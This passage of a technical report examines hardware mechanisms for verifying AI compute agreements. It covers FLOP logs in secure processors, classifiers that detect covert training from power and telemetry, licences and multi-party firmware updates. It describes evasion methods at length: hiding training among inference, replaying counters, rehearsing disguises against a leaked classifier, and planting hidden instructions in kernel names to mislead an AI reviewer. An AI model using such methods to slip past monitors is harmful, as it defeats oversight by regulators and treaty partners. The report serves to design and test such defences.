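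A chip that takes a second to send a long message could perform another 10^15 FLOP in that second, which the count in the message's prefix would not include. Petrie and Aarne therefore add an allowance to the count. If the chip exceeds the allowance before the message ends, the interlock stops the message. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the message ends, so that new inputs can't affect the rest of it. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't grow, because the other interlocks keep the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

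### Whether the log is small enough to send

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the FLOP count. A million sources take up 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. That is true of some training messages but not others, as the model in the section on formats shows. It has 70 billion weights and represents each token with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each.

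| Message | Size | Size of a 28 MB prefix by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients for the whole model | 140 GB | 0.02% |
| Partial result for 4,096 tokens | 67 MB | 42% |
| 64 tokens on their way to an expert | 1 MB | 27 times as large |
| Partial result for one token during text generation | 16 KB | 1,700 times as large |

Two chips that share one of the model's blocks exchange partial results twice. At full speed, they need about 3.9 milliseconds for the block's calculations. Sending two prefixes over NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second, would add about 0.06 milliseconds in each direction, or 1.6 per cent. Sending them through a 100-gigabyte-per-second network card would add 0.56 milliseconds, or about 15 per cent. The secure processor would also have to compare up to a million counts for every message, which may be harder than sending them.

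Most clusters are smaller than this. A run on 16,000 GPUs would at first need a log of only 450 kilobytes, but every restart adds new session IDs. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had restarted all 16,000 chips, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries, or 209 megabytes. Since the counts for finished sessions no longer change, the processors could replace them with a single entry, as long as every chip used the same entry.

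Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips. If each rack of 72 GPUs appeared as one source, the counts for a million chips would take up less than 400 kilobytes. Another option is to extend the allowance to a whole training step and send the log once per step. With 10,000 chips and ten-second steps, the allowances would total 10^20 FLOP, or 0.001 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run. Every interlock would have to stop its chip's messages if the chip exceeded its allowance, and the cluster's membership could not change during a step.

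### Computation that arrives as data

A developer could train a model on chips without secure processors, disguise the weights as training data and load them into a monitored cluster. The log would then omit most of the model's training. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would treat all data from outside the cluster as a separate source. The interlock would hash the data and record the hash and the amount of data in the log.

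These hashes need more space than the log estimate suggests. A million 32-byte hashes take up 32 megabytes, but if each of 10,000 chips recorded a new batch of data at each of 100,000 steps, there would be a billion hashes, or 32 gigabytes. The interlocks would have to combine them, for example in a hash tree.

An auditor could account for the data by inspecting them, perhaps through random samples, and publishing hashes of the data that people wrote. If the developer hid 140 gigabytes of weights in 60 terabytes of text (about 15 trillion tokens), the weights would make up only 0.23 per cent of the total, but 1,000 random samples would have a 90 per cent chance of including some of them. The auditor would still have to recognise the weights, which would be much harder if the developer had spread them across tiny changes in millions of images.

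*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests other evidence of where data came from, such as its position in a large public dataset or confirmation from the company that supplied it. The paper warns that the creator of a public dataset, or of a web page included in one, could hide a message in the data. Requiring old datasets would make this trick too slow to be practical, but models would miss recent information.

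Text written by another model is harder to account for. If that model ran on monitored chips, the log attached to its text includes all the computation used to train the model. A small classifier trained on 1,000 answers from a 10^26 FLOP model would therefore have a total above 10^26 FLOP, although hardly any of that computation went into making the classifier. If the text came from unmonitored chips, it has no log. A useful rule would have to define how much of one model's computation counts towards another's total.

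The alternative to an audit is an enforced delay. The interlock accepts outside data only with proof that the data's hash existed some time ago, for example in an auditor's records or on a public blockchain. A developer who splits one large run into several smaller ones must then wait before loading the weights from one run into the next.

Petrie and Aarne suppose that the chips stop at 10^26 FLOP and that outside data has to wait three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine waits between them, so the minimum is 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. The delay would also affect honest developers, who could not train on data less than three months old unless somebody audited it.

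A delay of a few seconds might be enough to prevent developers from secretly combining simultaneous runs, because chips that train one model normally exchange data at every step. The interlock could impose this delay itself by holding the data in a buffer.

Chatbot users can't wait even several seconds for every message, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data through and keep a record of the total. Setting the limit is difficult because a service that receives one megabyte of prompts per second takes in 140 gigabytes, the size of the 70-billion-parameter model, in less than two days. A stricter limit could apply to jobs whose compute graphs include writing to the weights.

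### Forming a cluster that the log can trust

The count is reliable only if every prefix comes from a genuine secure processor. The encrypted clusters described earlier are meant to ensure this, because each processor gives its session key only to declared recipients. If the processors look up these recipients in a local table, the cluster can form without informing anyone. If they have to query an outside authority, the authority learns the layout of every cluster before the work starts and can limit the bandwidth or duration of each connection.

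The outside authority could also reduce the encryption needed to set up a very large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips had to send data directly to all the others, the processors would have to encrypt nearly 10 billion copies of session keys. Some network switches need a secure processor as well. Nvidia's SHARP technology, for example, adds up data inside the switch, so the switch has to decrypt the data first and then encrypt the result.

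An operator could use the record of a cluster's membership to show that all the chips it bought for a data centre are connected to each other there, so none has gone elsewhere. The processors could also log where they send a model's weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest this would let a developer show that the weights have never left a named group of monitored chips.

An operator might mix monitored chips with others that keep no records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that each chip check its neighbours' certificates before working with them, or that the computer in charge of the cluster list all its members in the receipt. The chips would then need encryption or repeated challenges to ensure that nobody replaced a member later.

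One compromised processor could still falsify the log by leaving out its own chip's work or making the total far too high. Because the interlocks always keep the highest count, a false entry of 10^27 FLOP would spread through the cluster and never disappear. A rival government could use this to make an honest developer appear to have broken a limit. Each processor could sign its count to prevent others from changing it, but a typical 64-byte signature would increase an entry from 28 bytes to 92.

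### Systems made of weakly connected parts

The log adds up computation from different chips only when their data are combined. Suppose a developer trains eight expert models separately, each with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and then uses them together as one system. No expert's log exceeds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although training the whole system took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The total would appear later if the experts ran on monitored chips and one of those chips combined their answers, because that chip would receive all eight logs. But the developer could combine the answers on an ordinary computer, or a program could send each question to the most suitable expert, in which case the logs might never be combined. Many AI services already direct questions to different models, so a verifier would also need a rule for when several models count as one.

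In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues approach a related problem by limiting the bandwidth between small clusters of chips. The chips in each cluster agree on which chips belong to it and check that their combined speed is below a limit. They can then exchange data freely with each other, but only slowly with chips outside the cluster. The bandwidth limit could apply to an average over several days, so that an operator can load its data quickly at the start. Backups could leave at full speed if only the same cluster could decrypt them.

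How well this works depends on what the clusters need to exchange. At one megabyte per second, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 39 hours. That rules out ordinary training across clusters, because the chips would have to exchange gradients at every step, but a method that combines the weights every few days could work. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second, more than enough for finished models to work together. Petrie and colleagues accept that the limits would have to rely on assumptions about how much slow connections hold back training. They would set the permitted cluster size conservatively, since better algorithms will reduce the computation that a dangerous model requires.

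### Accounting for everything the chips did

To show that no forbidden training took place, an operator has to account for all its chips' capacity. But it might withhold the receipt for a forbidden job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to guard against this. A chip could keep a count of its receipts in storage that only trusted software can change. If the chip signs a statement that it has issued 412 receipts and the operator hands over 411, the verifier knows that one is missing. Alternatively, the chip could slow down unless it regularly receives confirmation that its receipts have reached the verifier.

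Idle and offline time needs receipts too, so that the verifier can check that all the periods add up to the whole month.

If the chips have no secure processors, the verifier has to estimate their capacity from outside. One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* measures how many hours the chips were active and compares this with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

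Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, and the paper reports values from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator declares 10^25 FLOP and the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96 per cent of the total.

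At 50 per cent utilisation, it accounts for only 5.6 million chip-hours. If the operator achieves 50 per cent but the verifier assumes 40, the operator can hide 1.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent but an honest operator reaches only 39, the operator appears to be hiding the same amount. The paper suggests that the verifier could help such an operator make its software more efficient, though this might mean giving technology to a rival.

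Another method estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use. But during training, chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so they perform more operations than the model requires. The verifier would have to limit this repetition, or the operator could present hidden work as repeated calculations. A third method compares the pattern of power use or network traffic with the pattern expected from the declared job. Somebody would have to test whether an operator could compress a job into fewer hours without changing its pattern.

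Operators can also exaggerate the declared work to hide other work. For example, an operator could submit a program containing useless calculations that the operator never performed, or declare nearly the same job twice. The verifier could search for duplicates and unused code, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes unused code as the hardest of these tricks to detect.

Adding up receipts can't reveal chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Finding them would require other methods, such as tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or encouraging employees to report hidden data centres. A state could also split a violation between undeclared work in a known data centre and work in a small hidden one, keeping each part below the level that inspectors look for. The paper suggests lowering that level for each type of check, for example to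 half the size of the violation that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Signed training records in 2026

Several existing systems produce signed records of training, but they serve companies and researchers more than regulators. The records from EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, described earlier, cover the code and data that a host computer loads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also mentions a limited open-source version of a workload certificate from 2023, apparently by Mithril Security. These records identify what went into a job, but a FLOP claim also depends on how long each chip worked and where its results went.

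*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed training claim should record, including hashes of the data, the training code and its version, the software environment, the settings, the type of accelerator, and the start and end times. The list does not include a FLOP total. The signature binds these records to the hash of the finished model, so users can check that the claim refers to the exact file they downloaded.

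*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs the training job itself. An engineer submits the model, dataset and settings, and the platform returns the trained model with a signed bill of materials, which lists everything that went into it. The platform signs everything with a single key pair, which prevents the engineer from changing the record but requires a verifier to trust whoever runs the platform.

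The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) goes further by recording progress during the run. It starts with a hash tree of the training documents and a cryptographic commitment to the initial weights. After each step or checkpoint, it adds the list of documents used, the test results and a commitment to the new weights. According to the paper, the ledger shows whether anyone has altered the record, but not whether the training took place as described.

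Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close that gap in *Training Witnesses*. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data and of the optimiser's state (the extra numbers the training program keeps for each weight). Each entry contains information from the previous one, so a trainer can't remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain. The system then reruns randomly selected updates to check that the declared training program produces the recorded results.

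Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a smaller fixed matrix and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights would almost certainly alter this fingerprint. Someone cheating would have to change many weights to keep the fingerprint the same, which makes the change easier to catch when the system repeats an update.

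They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs divided among several machines. Training the largest took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. That is near the top of the range that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept. Leading models are hundreds of times larger.

The weakest part is the signing key. In the practical version, a disguised program on the trainer's computer signs the record, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate the program. This may be reasonable for a public leaderboard where researchers compare training methods, which is their purpose, but a government with skilled engineers could probably reverse-engineer such a program. A secure processor could hold the key instead, but the record would still cover only the training run the trainer chose to submit.

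## Classifying workloads without a description

When a developer submits no record or description of a job, or the verifier wants to check one independently, the secure processor can try to infer the type of workload from signs such as power draw, memory use and traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne call this automated scanning. Developers don't have to change anything, but the result is a statistical guess.

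In 2024, Heim and colleagues sorted AI workloads into four categories: design (experiments with models and data), training, enhancement (refining a trained model, sometimes with reinforcement learning) and deployment. The simplest clue to the category is the number and type of chips a customer requests.

### What training looks like from outside

In each training step, the forward pass runs data through the model, the backward pass computes the gradients, and the optimiser update changes the weights. The update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. In a large run, power also falls while the chips exchange and combine their gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model a cycle of roughly one second in which power drops by about 30 per cent during this exchange. Because the chips are synchronised,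 the cycle should be visible in the whole building's power draw.

Inference has no backward pass or weight update. Processing a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, but during token generation they mostly wait for weights to arrive from memory. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, which tends to prevent a steady rhythm. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes power swinging between idle and near-peak as requests arrive in bursts.

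No single reading reliably separates training from other workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) measured arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP per byte moved to or from memory, for 286 set-ups that did no training. About a third fell within the range typical of training, so a classifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

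### Workloads that blur the line

Reinforcement learning mixes the training and inference patterns, because generating attempts at a problem is ordinary inference and learning from the best ones is training. If generation takes 80 per cent of the time, most short recordings will contain only inference. Developers can also use separate chips for generation and training. The generating chips then never run a backward pass, and the only sign of training on them is that they keep receiving new weights.

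None of the experiments described below reports a reinforcement learning run. In the nearest test, Rahman and Tajdari diluted training with up to 20 times as much inference. A classifier that had not seen this trick detected it 87 per cent of the time on average.

Heavy traffic between chips doesn't by itself indicate training, because chips that share a model exchange a lot of data even when they only answer requests. The verifier would have to look for the large exchange of gradients that training adds at each step. Kimpson and colleagues warn that inference may also repeat a cycle much like that of training, for example on servers dedicated to processing prompts or during a bulk evaluation job.

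### Experiments with and without disguise

The idea comes from supercomputing. In 2020 Copos and Peisert used power readings to identify programs, and in 2022 Tang and colleagues published a challenge to classify jobs on MIT's Supercloud cluster. Kimpson points out that the earlier power studies assumed an operator with nothing to hide. Some current work still has aims other than verification. *Minos* (2026), for example, groups GPU programs by their power patterns to help data centres manage electricity.

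Four studies from 2026 consider an operator who cheats. Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables. Kimpson used a similar probe to look for departures from declared work. In a separate study, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre's electricity meter.

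| Study | Data | Classes | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training or not | 98.2% accuracy; 3.1% false positives | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | Training, inference, non-AI | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | Declared or not | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected |
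| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | Training or not | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows detected |

Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2 per cent overstates how well the classifier detects unfamiliar disguises, because it had usually seen other examples of the same disguise. They invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. When they left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, detection averaged about 92 per cent. The hardest disguise to detect was a small adapter trained amid a lot of inference. Disguised training on several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6 per cent or more, but no test used more than eight.

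These results also assume honest counters. An operator who controls the software could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one.

An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then tried four ways of disguising training, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The most successful disguise again hid small adapter updates among inference, but an extra rule that looked for the brief dip in power during the update caught nearly all of these cases. However, their inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not token generation.

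Their detectors didn't transfer well to new recordings. When Kimpson applied the two published versions, one flagged every window of honest prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed a hidden training run that shared the GPU with inference. Both studies recorded the same type of GPU with the same type of probe, but their workloads, sampling rates and filtering differed, and a verifier would face such differences too.

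Kimpson's own monitor learns only from declared work, so it needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds. But the model had only 168 million parameters, and the false alarm test included less than half an hour of token generation. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but the true rate could still be about six false alarms an hour.

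A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. With a badly chosen set of reference recordings, Kimpson's monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training and gave no other sign of failure. Verifiers would therefore have to test a monitor regularly on known training runs, including some that closely resemble the declared work.

The simulated study suggests that hiding training from a building's meter might take much more computation. The detector follows the training rhythm as it drifts, and needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The best disguise varied the amount of work between updates and hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows from the detector. In a real test with a 30-million-parameter model, training this way took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. This would be a large increase if it also held for models thousands of times bigger.

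Nobody has yet checked the simulated inference against measurements from a real data centre. An operator could also install batteries to smooth out the power swings. The verifier could then put a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would have to charge and discharge in the rhythm of the training. If an agreement permits small training runs, the verifier also has to know how large a run is, and power readings help less with that. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, finds that the readings put only a weak limit on hidden computation. The limit becomes about 20 times tighter when the verifier adds a series of further checks and assumptions.

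### Why a good test produces mostly false alarms

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 out of 100,000 jobs break a rule. A test catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest jobs. It will flag about 10 real violations and about 1,000 of the 99,990 honest jobs:

share of flags that are correct = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%

At Rahman and Tajdari's false positive rate, the same test would produce about 3,060 false alarms. Their rate applies to 30-second windows, and a long job contains many of those, so the number of honest jobs flagged would depend on how the verifier combined the results. At the rate implied by Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce about 27,000 alarms a day.

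The most effective remedy is to test fewer jobs. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs use enough chips to matter, and all 10 violations are among them, the number of false alarms falls from 1,000 to about 10. This works for rules about very large training runs but not for rules about small ones.

The verifier can also combine evidence from successive windows before reaching a verdict. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so judging each one separately with a 1 per cent error rate would mean nearly three false alarms a day. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without forbidden training, and still caught 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise for a day.

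A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent tests with the error rates in the example would reduce 1,000 false alarms to 10. But an inference job with a steady rhythm might look like training in both its power draw and its network traffic, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### Secret and open classifiers

An operator with a copy of the classifier can adjust a forbidden workload until it passes. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in their last round. In one attack, the operator ran the copy during training and switched to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30 per cent. Attacks of this kind escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on some of these attacks, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of the ones it hadn't seen.

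Keeping the classifier secret would make such rehearsals much harder, because a state could not be sure its disguise worked until it tried it on monitored chips. But Petrie and Aarne think keeping the classifier secret from a state would be difficult, and some agreements depend on every party being able to inspect the mechanism. A government accused on the basis of a secret test could not check whether its rival had designed the test to flag that government's software.

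Disclosing how a classifier works does less damage if the classifier relies on something the operator can't easily change. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings and its threshold. The operator can still evade detection, but only by making training less efficient. An open test of this kind looks more promising for a treaty than a secret one, while a domestic regulator could reasonably keep some details secret.

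Petrie and Aarne suggest another deterrent, periodically updating the classifier and running the new version on old logs. Even a state that had obtained today's classifier could not know what a later one would detect. This would not deter a state willing to cheat openly, and the later classifier might detect the violation long after the forbidden model was finished. Each new version would also produce new false alarms about old jobs.

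The verifier would have to keep the raw readings, since a later classifier might need details that today's summaries leave out. Nine counters read once a second produce about 3 megabytes per chip per day at four bytes per reading. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes 10 million readings a second, or 1.7 terabytes a day at two bytes each. Their classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate at a rate 256 times lower, which would produce less than 7 gigabytes a day.

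### A language model as reviewer

Petrie and Aarne also propose having a language model read the kernel logs and usage statistics to look for more sophisticated disguises. The model would run on the monitored chips or on separate secure hardware at the same site, so the developer could be confident the logs never left the site. The verifier could replace the model as better ones appeared. The model's output would have to be limited to little more than a verdict, because a written explanation could reveal the developer's methods.

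They don't report any test of this idea. A chip that runs 600 kernels a second would produce about 12,000 tokens a second if each log entry took 20 tokens, so the reviewer would have to work from samples or summaries. A developer could also try to mislead the reviewer with kernel names that contain false explanations or hidden instructions. This approach therefore seems better suited to examining jobs that a simpler classifier has already flagged.

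### How a wrongly flagged developer could clear itself

A flagged job resembles forbidden work but may not have broken a rule. Kimpson's monitor, for example, flags a run that computes updates and then discards them all, even though such a run trains nothing. Kimpson compares a flag to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

The developer may not want to explain a secret workload. Petrie and Aarne suggest it could instead produce a minimal example, a different and harmless job that triggers the same false alarm. Suppose the classifier flags a developer's overnight evaluation of a secret model. The developer could write a short program that runs a public model on public documents with the same timing. The verifier could read the program, confirm that it never changes the weights, and see whether the classifier flags it too.

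This would show that the classifier makes such mistakes, but not that it made one in this case. A cheating developer could prepare a harmless workload that imitates its training run. A developer could provide stronger evidence by giving the secure processor a compute graph of the flagged job. If the processor had kept hashes of the job's data and results, it could recompute a sample of the operations and report only that none of them changed the weights.

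The verifier could then add the harmless example to the classifier's training data, so that similar jobs would no longer cause alarms. But this would give a dishonest developer a reason to submit examples that resemble training as closely as possible.

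## Turning verified claims into automatic compliance decisions

A classifier provides statistical evidence, so its flag can only start an inquiry. Signed receipts are more exact, so a secure processor could check them against a rule and permit, report or block the work without waiting for a person.

### One rule and one training run

Suppose several governments agree that a job may run if it meets any one of three conditions. Either an approver has signed the model, or the cluster's speed is below a limit S, or the total computation behind the result is below a limit L. In simplified code, the rule might look like this:

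```
S = 10^17 FLOP per second
L = 10^25 FLOP

allowed(job) =
    approver_signed(job.model, job.graph)
    or job.cluster_speed < S
    or job.total_flop < L

before the run:
    if not allowed(declared job): block

during the run:
    if not allowed(job including its next step): block
    if sampled results do not match: report
```

The signature check shows whether an approver has signed the model, the encrypted cluster's member list gives the cluster's speed, and the FLOP log gives the total FLOP used. The signature has to cover the compute graph as well as the model. Otherwise, a developer could load approved weights and train them further without limit.

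Now suppose a developer wants to train a new model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. A common estimate is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

No approver can have signed a model that doesn't exist yet, and the cluster is 100 times faster than S, so the job has to qualify under L.

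1. **Static check.** The secure processors work out the total from the declared graph and add any computation that went into the starting weights. These weights are random, so there is nothing to add. The total is below L, and the run starts.
2. **Monitoring.** At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run takes about 18 days. The processors keep the FLOP log and recompute a sample of the results. If a few results don't match, they send a report, since it would be wasteful to stop 10,000 chips over what may be a rounding difference.
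3. **Decision.** The run ends below the limit, and the developer doesn't have to tell anyone about it. The developer then asks for 12 more days of training. This would bring the total to about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so the static check blocks it. Ten more days would bring it to 9.8 × 10^24, which is allowed. If the developer declares ten days and keeps going, the processors stop the chips from exchanging data when the log reaches L.

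The rule also applies when a developer combines finished work. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues describe secure processors that block the merging of intermediate results if the merged total would exceed a threshold. Two separate runs of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would each be legal, but the chips would block averaging the two models' weights. They also suggest giving trusted owners a licence for a higher limit.

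A rule can require an action as well as forbid one. For example, the processors could pause training at a certain FLOP total until the model has undergone an automated test for dangerous capabilities. Depending on the result, training could continue, or the developer might first have to run more tests or improve security. Chips that serve models could be set to load a large model only with a receipt from the test. The processors could also withhold the finished weights until a regulator signs a confirmation that it has the results. Petrie and colleagues point out that the same method could force a developer to share the weights themselves with treaty partners or investors.

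### Requests, commitments, rules and licences

The same receipts can support four arrangements, which differ in who controls the chip.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the chip may run | What happens if the operator wants to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on request | The operator | The chip does the work, but the operator can't produce a clean record |
| Binding commitment | The operator, until an end date it chose | The chip refuses until the commitment expires |
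| Enforced rule | Whoever signs the rules | The chip refuses |
| Expiring licence | Whoever issues the licences | The issuer doesn't renew the licence, and the chip stops when it runs out |

If a chip reports only on request, its operator can refuse. A government can make refusal illegal, but compliance then depends on a credible penalty, so this approach works better against a domestic company than against a terrorist group or a powerful state.

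To make a binding commitment, the operator loads a ruleset that it can't remove before a set date, and the secure processor proves this to others. Two rival states could each commit on condition that the other does the same. Neither would want to commit all its chips first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns committing part of their stock. If each step covers a tenth of the chips, the state that moves first risks only that tenth. The states could also promise to renew well before expiry, say a month ahead, so that if one missed a renewal, the other would have a month to react.

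An automatically enforced rule applies to all operators alike and prevents violations instead of punishing them, while a licence lets an authority treat operators differently. The authority could refuse one company permission for a large training run for a reason no chip can detect, such as a failed audit. A chip might need a licence for all work or only for risky work.

Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might be enough to add licences to existing chips. The authority could renew a licence only after auditors had received evidence that the operator was following the rules. This would turn reporting into a form of enforcement, with a person making the decision. No program would have to judge every workload, but the authority would have to process the evidence before each renewal deadline.

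Licences could also help when chips disappear. If a government reports that 5,000 chips were lost in transit, its rivals may suspect that they are in a secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the government could rebuild confidence by proving that nobody has issued licences for the missing chips. This is difficult to prove because the issuer would probably need hardware evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

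A location rule works similarly. The chip contacts a trusted server, measures how long the reply takes, and restricts itself if the server is too far away. The server's owner could disable a particular chip by ignoring its requests. The chip could hide its identity to prevent this, although the owner might then refuse to answer any anonymous request.

### What the operator knows and the rule writer doesn't

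As the interim report noted, an operator using verification can arrange its own work to make compliance easy to prove. For example, a weather laboratory might use thousands of chips to adjust a simulation until it fits past measurements, and these calculations may look very much like training a model. With verification, the laboratory can use standard kernels, declare a fixed compute graph and restart the chips between jobs to get an exact FLOP count. It can also ask the verifier beforehand which records it would accept.

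An automatically enforced rule must either permit or block every workload, including kinds its writers never considered, such as weather simulations. If it blocks unfamiliar work, a laboratory that runs those simulations can't use its computers, but if it permits such work, an AI developer can disguise training as a simulation. Aarne and Petrie describe the general task as writing a program that can tell, from technical information alone, whether any computation is dangerous. The people writing that program would be making rules about technology that even its developers don't yet fully understand.

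How hard it is to automate a compliance decision depends on the rule. A limit on total FLOP requires only arithmetic, and a list of approved models requires only a comparison of hashes. A rule against "unsafe" models requires a definition that nobody has. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, while developers of other powerful models share verified test results. This division seems the most practical because people decide the questions that a program can't settle.

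Enforcement may also make a treaty less stable. In the game-theoretic model described in the first section, a state has no reason to break an agreement as long as:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

Under an agreement based on verification, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once with its own chips. Under enforced rules, its chips remain restricted until it also finds a way around the mechanism, which gives the cheater a longer lead. With the first section's figures for the value of winning (1.5) and the chance of catastrophe (10 per cent), cheating first has an expected value of 0.81 if it gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the agreement holds. If the chance of winning is 90 per cent, the expected value rises to 1.22 and cheating is the better choice.

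There are two arguments that verification would be less stable. An agreement based on verification leaves everyone with chips that can immediately do forbidden work, so a very fast race could start if the agreement collapsed. And if a few hours of forbidden work could give one side a decisive advantage, detection would come too late. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find the second scenario particularly plausible. On balance, they expected verification to be more stable, provided that it addressed the risks that led to the agreement.

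### Why the plan for private, automatic enforcement changed

In the original flexHEG plan, outlined in the first section, chips would enforce all the agreed rules by themselves and never report to anyone. The plan also assumed the chips would have no software bugs and would resist any physical attack.

By 2025 its designers doubted that this was possible, partly because a chip can't detect malicious intent. For example, a program that searches for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

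This also undermines the promise of privacy, because if the chip can't decide whether a job is acceptable, someone outside has to receive information about the job. The inspections and chip register that the 2025 report added reduce privacy further.

The original plan also relied on rules that would limit future rules, so that no later update could make the chips report to a government. This would require a permanent layer of firmware that rejects any forbidden update. Its designers would have to define terms like "back door" and "phoning home" in a formal language general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to be sure what an update does. The layer would also have to be correct from the start, since nobody could repair it. Even if all this were possible, the governments that control the rules might choose not to limit their own power.

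Petrie and colleagues therefore concluded that giving up automatic enforcement was the best way to protect privacy. In this version, chips only verify claims, perhaps with binding commitments that their owners accept voluntarily, and nobody can force an update. Verification still requires the owner to disclose some information to a verifier, but the owner can see what it is and can refuse.

### Who can change the rules

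Any system of enforced rules needs a way to change them. Petrie and Aarne propose that the secure processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. The processor stores each party's public key and carries out these steps:

1. It computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It ignores signatures from unknown parties and repeated signatures from the same party.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the stored key.
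4. It installs the update once it has found *k* valid signatures.

With five governments and *k* = 4, it takes two governments to stop an update. In general, blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) The number of signatures required can vary with the type of change. Raising L within an agreed range might need three, while replacing the whole program might need all five.

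A coalition could use its majority against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only that country uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to demand a veto, and their basic design requires every member of a small group of states to sign. Smaller countries could share one vote as a bloc. A veto protects against abuse, but it also lets the government least worried about a risk block a rule against it.

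A signed update has no effect on a chip that never installs it. This hardly matters for verification, because the chip's attestation shows which version it is running. For enforcement, each firmware version could expire after a period such as three months, or each licence could specify the oldest version that the chip may run.

As with model approvals, shorter licences reduce the delay before a change takes effect but create more work. A million chips would need four million three-month licences a year, or 52 million weekly ones. Operators can install them without an internet connection by carrying the files in by hand or using a data diode, a link that lets data in but not out. If a chip tracks time only by counting the cycles it has performed, an operator could save up permitted time by leaving the chip unused.

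If the rules expire and the approvers can't agree, all the chips could stop. A government that had secretly found a way around the mechanism could exploit this by refusing to sign anything, which would disable its rivals' chips while its own kept working. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the existing rules.

It is hard to decide how many approvers should have to agree to an extension. If one signature is enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two could threaten the third by refusing to sign. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody can secretly approve two conflicting versions. The details still need research.

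### Fallback rules and exemptions

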